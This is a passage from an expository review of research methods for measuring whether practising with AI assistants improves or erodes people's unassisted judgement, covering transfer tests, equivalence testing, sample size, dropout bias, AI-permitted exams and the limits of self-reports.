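In a workplace, researchers can rarely assign some people to practise and others to do something unrelated. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly choosing when each person gets and loses the tool, while some people have it throughout and others never do. In the Polish colonoscopy clinics, this design would have left some doctors without AI during the same busy winter, so the effect of the workload could not have been mistaken for an effect of the AI. Trattner adds that nobody should withhold help from real, high-stakes decisions just to measure what happens. Doctors could be tested on recorded examinations instead.

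### Choosing the new cases

New claims can be more or less like the ones people practised on. If people practised on the sports drink, a claim about an energy bar that researchers had tried only on trained athletes would test *near transfer*, because both the subject and the flaw are similar. The reading app tests *far transfer*, because the same flaw appears in a different subject. Someone who had learned only to be wary of sports products would do well on the energy bar and badly on the app. Trattner places claims between near and far transfer if they are on the same subject but rest on a different kind of evidence, such as a survey instead of a trial.

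The test also has to reward people for believing good evidence. In his theory paper, Trattner does this by pairing different evidence with the same claim, that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise.

| Evidence | Right response |
|---|---|
| A trial in adults who rarely exercise found that it helped | Accept |
| A trial in adults who rarely exercise found that it did harm, though it helped trained athletes | Reject |
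| The only trial was in trained athletes, and it helped them | Withhold judgement |

People who have only become more suspicious will get the last version right and the first one wrong. Trattner also recommends including claims that barely pass the check, such as one supported by a trial in office workers who rarely exercise. People who reject that trial because office workers are a special group have learned the rule but apply it too widely.

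Some test claims should require a rule that nobody practised. If people improve as much on these as on claims that require a practised rule, they have probably become more careful in general or changed their response tendency, rather than learned a particular rule.

Differences in difficulty between sets of claims can also be mistaken for learning or forgetting, as may have happened in the first Indian test of *Bad News*. Researchers can avoid this by preparing three sets, A, B and C, and giving a third of the participants the order ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, so that each set appears equally often at each stage. A comparison between randomly assigned groups is less affected by these differences because both groups take the same final test, but researchers need the rotation to claim that people improved or got worse over time.

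### When researchers can say there was no difference

To claim that two kinds of practice are equally good, researchers need to show that the confidence interval for the difference between them lies within limits they chose beforehand. Finding no significant difference is not enough. The usual test uses the 90% interval, so with a limit of 5 points in either direction, an interval from −3 to +3 would support the claim, but one from −8 to +8 would not.

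Trattner reports that, in a study by Wiles and colleagues, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. On a later test without it, they showed no sign of having learned more than a comparison group that had used ordinary online resources. It looks as if the consultants could check such work only while they had the assistant. As with many null results, to establish this, the interval for the later difference between the groups would have to be narrow enough to rule out any meaningful gain or loss.

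Narrow intervals require many participants. In Trattner's simulations, scores on an 18-claim test had a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points. At that spread, showing that two groups differ by less than 2 points takes about 530 people per group. Showing that they differ by less than 1 point takes about 2,100 per group, because halving the limit quadruples the number of people needed.

They also take a lot of claims, because practice may help with some claims more than with others. Suppose that each group has n people with an SD of s, and that the effect of practice varies from claim to claim with an SD of w. With m claims, the standard error of the difference between groups, a measure of its uncertainty, is roughly

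√(2s²/n + w²/m).

With 530 people in each group, the uncertainty due to people is about 0.7 points. If w is 6 points, which is only a guess, using 18 claims adds an uncertainty of 1.4 points, and recruiting more people won't reduce it. Even with unlimited participants, the 90% interval would extend 2.3 points on either side, too wide for a limit of 2. The study could show that practice made no difference on those 18 claims, but not on claims of that kind in general. With 100 claims, the uncertainty due to claims would fall to 0.6 points. Researchers can give different claims to different people, so nobody would have to judge all 100.

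### People who do not come back

The longer the delay, the more people miss the final test. Suppose one group of 100 practises with AI and another practises without it, and both would average 70% if everyone took the test. If 20 people in the AI group drop out, and they would have averaged 50%, the remaining 80 average 75%. If nobody drops out of the other group, AI practice would appear to be 5 points better.

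Dropout can bias the comparison even when both groups lose the same number of people, because weak students may leave one group while busy ones leave the other. Trattner recommends reporting how many people each group lost and what those people were like at the start, then working out how the result would change if they had done unusually badly or well. The study should estimate the effect for everyone the researchers assigned to a group, including those who never returned.

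If researchers expect 80% of participants to return, recruiting 25% more than they need should leave about the right number. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it can still be biased if the people who return differ from those who don't.

### A real attempt with health claims

In a study that Trattner summarises, researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources. Everyone practised on ten health claims. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims, using cards with evidence but no AI verdict.

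The study found no learning advantage for people who judged the evidence before seeing the AI's answer. Their odds of a right answer were about 21% lower than those of the answer-first group, with a 95% interval from 38% lower to almost exactly equal (p = .052). If the answer-first group got 70% right, the evidence-first group would score about 5 points lower, with an interval from 11 points lower to no difference.

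The result doesn't show whether the evidence-first design did harm or had no effect. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but the researchers also could not show that it was within 5 points. The groups also differed in how much feedback they saw and whether they could revise their answers, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of answering first.

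The researchers also tried to measure what the AI added at the end of practice. People in both AI groups judged eight more claims, the first four with the AI and the last four without it.

| Group | First four, with AI | Last four, without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 points |
| Evidence-first | 92.1% | 64.3% | 27.7 points |

These gaps can't be read as TRC, and they are not enough to show that the evidence-first group depended more on the AI, because everyone had the AI first. By the last four claims, people may have been tired, which would widen the gap, or better practised, which would narrow it. They may also have reacted to losing the AI, as people may have done in the fraction experiments. Shuffling the claims, as the researchers did, makes the two halves equally difficult on average but doesn't solve any of these problems.

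For each new claim, researchers should randomly assign whether the person has the AI. These extra claims also give the AI groups more advice before the delayed test, so Trattner suggests that a random half of the participants skip them. Results from that half give a cleaner estimate of the effect of practice.

The study also can't show whether practice helped people catch mistakes, because the AI was always right. It can't show whether people had improved since the start either, because everyone judged the same claims within each stage and nobody went without practice. Still, the researchers tested people on new claims after more than a week, which few of the other experiments did.

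### Exams that allow AI

An otherwise well-designed test can fail to measure learning if one group keeps the AI. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined ten studies in which a total of 1,069 students learned to program with or without AI. They measured the effect on exam scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

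| Exam | Studies | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI barred for everyone | 7 | −0.06 SD (−0.36 to 0.24) |
| AI allowed for students who had learned with it | 3 | 0.76 SD (0.24 to 1.28) |
| All studies together | 10 | 0.14 SD (−0.18 to 0.47) |

When only one group has the AI in the exam, the difference between the groups includes both what students learned and what the AI adds on the day:

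[Y(c, with AI) − Y(k, without AI)] = TRC + ETE.

In Trattner's example, if the AI group kept its AI on the delayed test and the AI still added 20 points, the group's score would rise from 70% to about 90%. That would put it 20 points ahead of the group that practised without AI, but none of that lead would come from learning. Wang and Baiocchi call this combined effect of practising and testing with AI the *global effect*, and point out that many trials of algorithmic assistance are implicitly designed to measure it. Measuring it makes sense for an employer deciding whether to buy a tool, but not for a teacher who wants to know what students have learned.

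We therefore can't answer either question from the average of 0.14 SD across all ten studies. The difference between 0.76 and −0.06 is probably mostly due to the AI in the exam, but three studies is a very small number, and they may have differed from the other seven in other ways. More than half of the ten were not ordinary randomized experiments.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the benefits do not transfer to settings without AI. The seven studies show no sign of transfer, but their interval runs from a loss of 0.36 SD to a gain of 0.24 SD, and an effect at either end would matter to a school.

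### Why asking people is not enough

People are often poor judges even of how well they have just done, so asking them what they learned is an unreliable substitute for testing them, though a much easier one. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test and asked them afterwards how many they had solved. The second experiment also offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

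| Group | People | Solved | Thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People in both groups overestimated how well they did by about the same amount, so their own sense of their performance is a poor measure with or without AI. This experiment therefore doesn't show that AI made them worse judges of themselves. Their confidence in individual answers was not much better as a measure. With ChatGPT, it averaged 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong.

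Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people judged their assisted performance, not what they learned. They came closer to measuring learning in their first experiment, when they asked people who had used ChatGPT how many of the problems they would have solved without it. The average answer was 11.6, but 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. The participants probably overestimated what they could do alone, though they may have been somewhat more capable than the earlier group.

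People sometimes underestimate how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. On average they did better than they had predicted, by 0.9 questions if they had practised without AI and by 0.5 if they had used an ordinary AI assistant. The differences among the experiment's five groups could easily be due to chance. Since people overestimate themselves on some tests and underestimate themselves on others, researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

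Self-reports of learning can be wrong. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, even though they did worse on the exam. Self-reports can still show whether people enjoyed the work or would use the tool again. They also matter because a student who wrongly feels well prepared may stop studying too soon.

### How the main studies compare

The table shows what some of the main studies compared and when they tested people. "Lower" and "higher" describe the people who had used AI.

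| Study | Compared with | Test items | Delay after using AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina: meals, with recommendations and explanations | Right-or-wrong feedback | Same facts, new meals | Minutes | No clear difference |
| Buçinca and colleagues: exercises, with contrastive explanations | Practice without AI | New questions of the same kind | Minutes | Higher |
| Vicente and colleagues: tissue samples | Practice without AI | New samples | None | Lower where the AI had been wrong |
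| He and colleagues: lung scans | Practice without AI | New scans | None | Higher |
| Rani and colleagues: news | No other group | New items | Minutes, or two weeks | Fell over the month after AI use, unclear after two weeks |
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy theories | Unrelated AI chat | The theory discussed | Two months | Weaker false belief |
| Corbett and Tangen: psychology myths | Unrelated AI chat | The myth discussed | Two months | Weaker false belief |
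| Bastani and colleagues: mathematics with GPT Base | Practice with textbooks | Similar problems | Same lesson | Probably lower |
| Liu and colleagues: fractions and reading | Practice without AI | Mostly new problems | Minutes | Lower |
| Shen and Tamkin: programming | Coding without AI | Questions on the same library | Minutes | Lower |
| Contractor and Reyes: essay topics | Study without AI | New questions, same topic | One week | Probably higher |
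| Barcaui: presentations | Study without AI | Questions on all the topics presented | About 45 days | Lower |
| Strömberg and colleagues: school exams | Students who never used AI, not assigned at random | Ordinary exams | Still using AI | Lower |
| Budzyń and colleagues: colonoscopy | The same doctors earlier | New patients | Still using AI on other days | Lower, cause uncertain |
| Autor and colleagues: patent law | Work without AI | A new draft | End of three months' use | Higher for senior lawyers, unclear for junior ones |
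| Health claims, summarised by Trattner | Another way of presenting the AI | New claims | Eight days | Unclear |

Some of the apparent conflicts arise because the studies used different control conditions. One compared conversations about conspiracy theories with a chat about pets, while another compared fraction practice with AI to fraction practice without it.

The table also lacks a randomised comparison, on new cases a week or more after the AI was removed, between people who had used AI and people who had not. Most of the experiments that waited a week or more tested the same beliefs or topics, and most of those with new cases tested people within minutes. The news study used new items after two weeks but had no comparison group. The health study used new claims after eight days, but Trattner's summary compares only the two AI groups.

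### If the AI is always there

All of this assumes that unassisted performance matters, but it may not if people will have an AI assistant available for the rest of their lives. Philosophers have defended a version of this objection. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook or computer can, under some conditions, be part of a person's thinking. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, describes their view as treating technology as a "cognitive prosthetic" when people can rely on it. On that view, a test without AI would take away part of what people normally think with.

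A loss of unaided accuracy may matter little if the AI is almost always available. Suppose people who practise with AI end up 10 points less accurate without it than people who practised alone. If the AI is unavailable for one judgement in 100, this lowers their average accuracy by only 0.1 points. A slight improvement in how well they use the AI the rest of the time would make up for that.

But the one judgement in 100 that people must make without the assistant may not be an ordinary one. Bainbridge's plant operators had to take over just when the plant needed unusual skill. The assistant can also be wrong when it is available. If it is wrong one time in ten, people need to be able to notice its errors ten times as often as they need to manage an outage. Trattner argues that people who judge well only with the assistant are the least able to tell when it is wrong, and that human oversight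 of AI assumes that people can judge its output.

This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. The students in the tissue experiment could classify almost every sample alone, yet they gave the AI's wrong answer 35% of the time. Trainees who had learned to read lung scans with AI became more accurate when working alone, but not clearly better at rejecting its mistakes. People who can do the task still need to use that ability when the AI disagrees with them. Trattner's theory predicts that people with better unassisted judgement will reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but nobody has tested this yet.

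A test without AI is therefore not enough for people who will nearly always have it. They should also judge new cases with an AI that is sometimes wrong, and researchers should score the cases where it is right separately from those where it is wrong. People who do well on both tests can work through an outage and catch the AI's mistakes, but those who do well only when the AI is right can't do either.

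Trattner thinks unassisted skill matters most for tasks that people do repeatedly, can learn a method for, are likely to face without similar help, and may do real damage by getting wrong. A doctor who reads scans every day has good reason to keep the skill, but someone who asks an AI to convert a recipe from ounces to grams probably doesn't.
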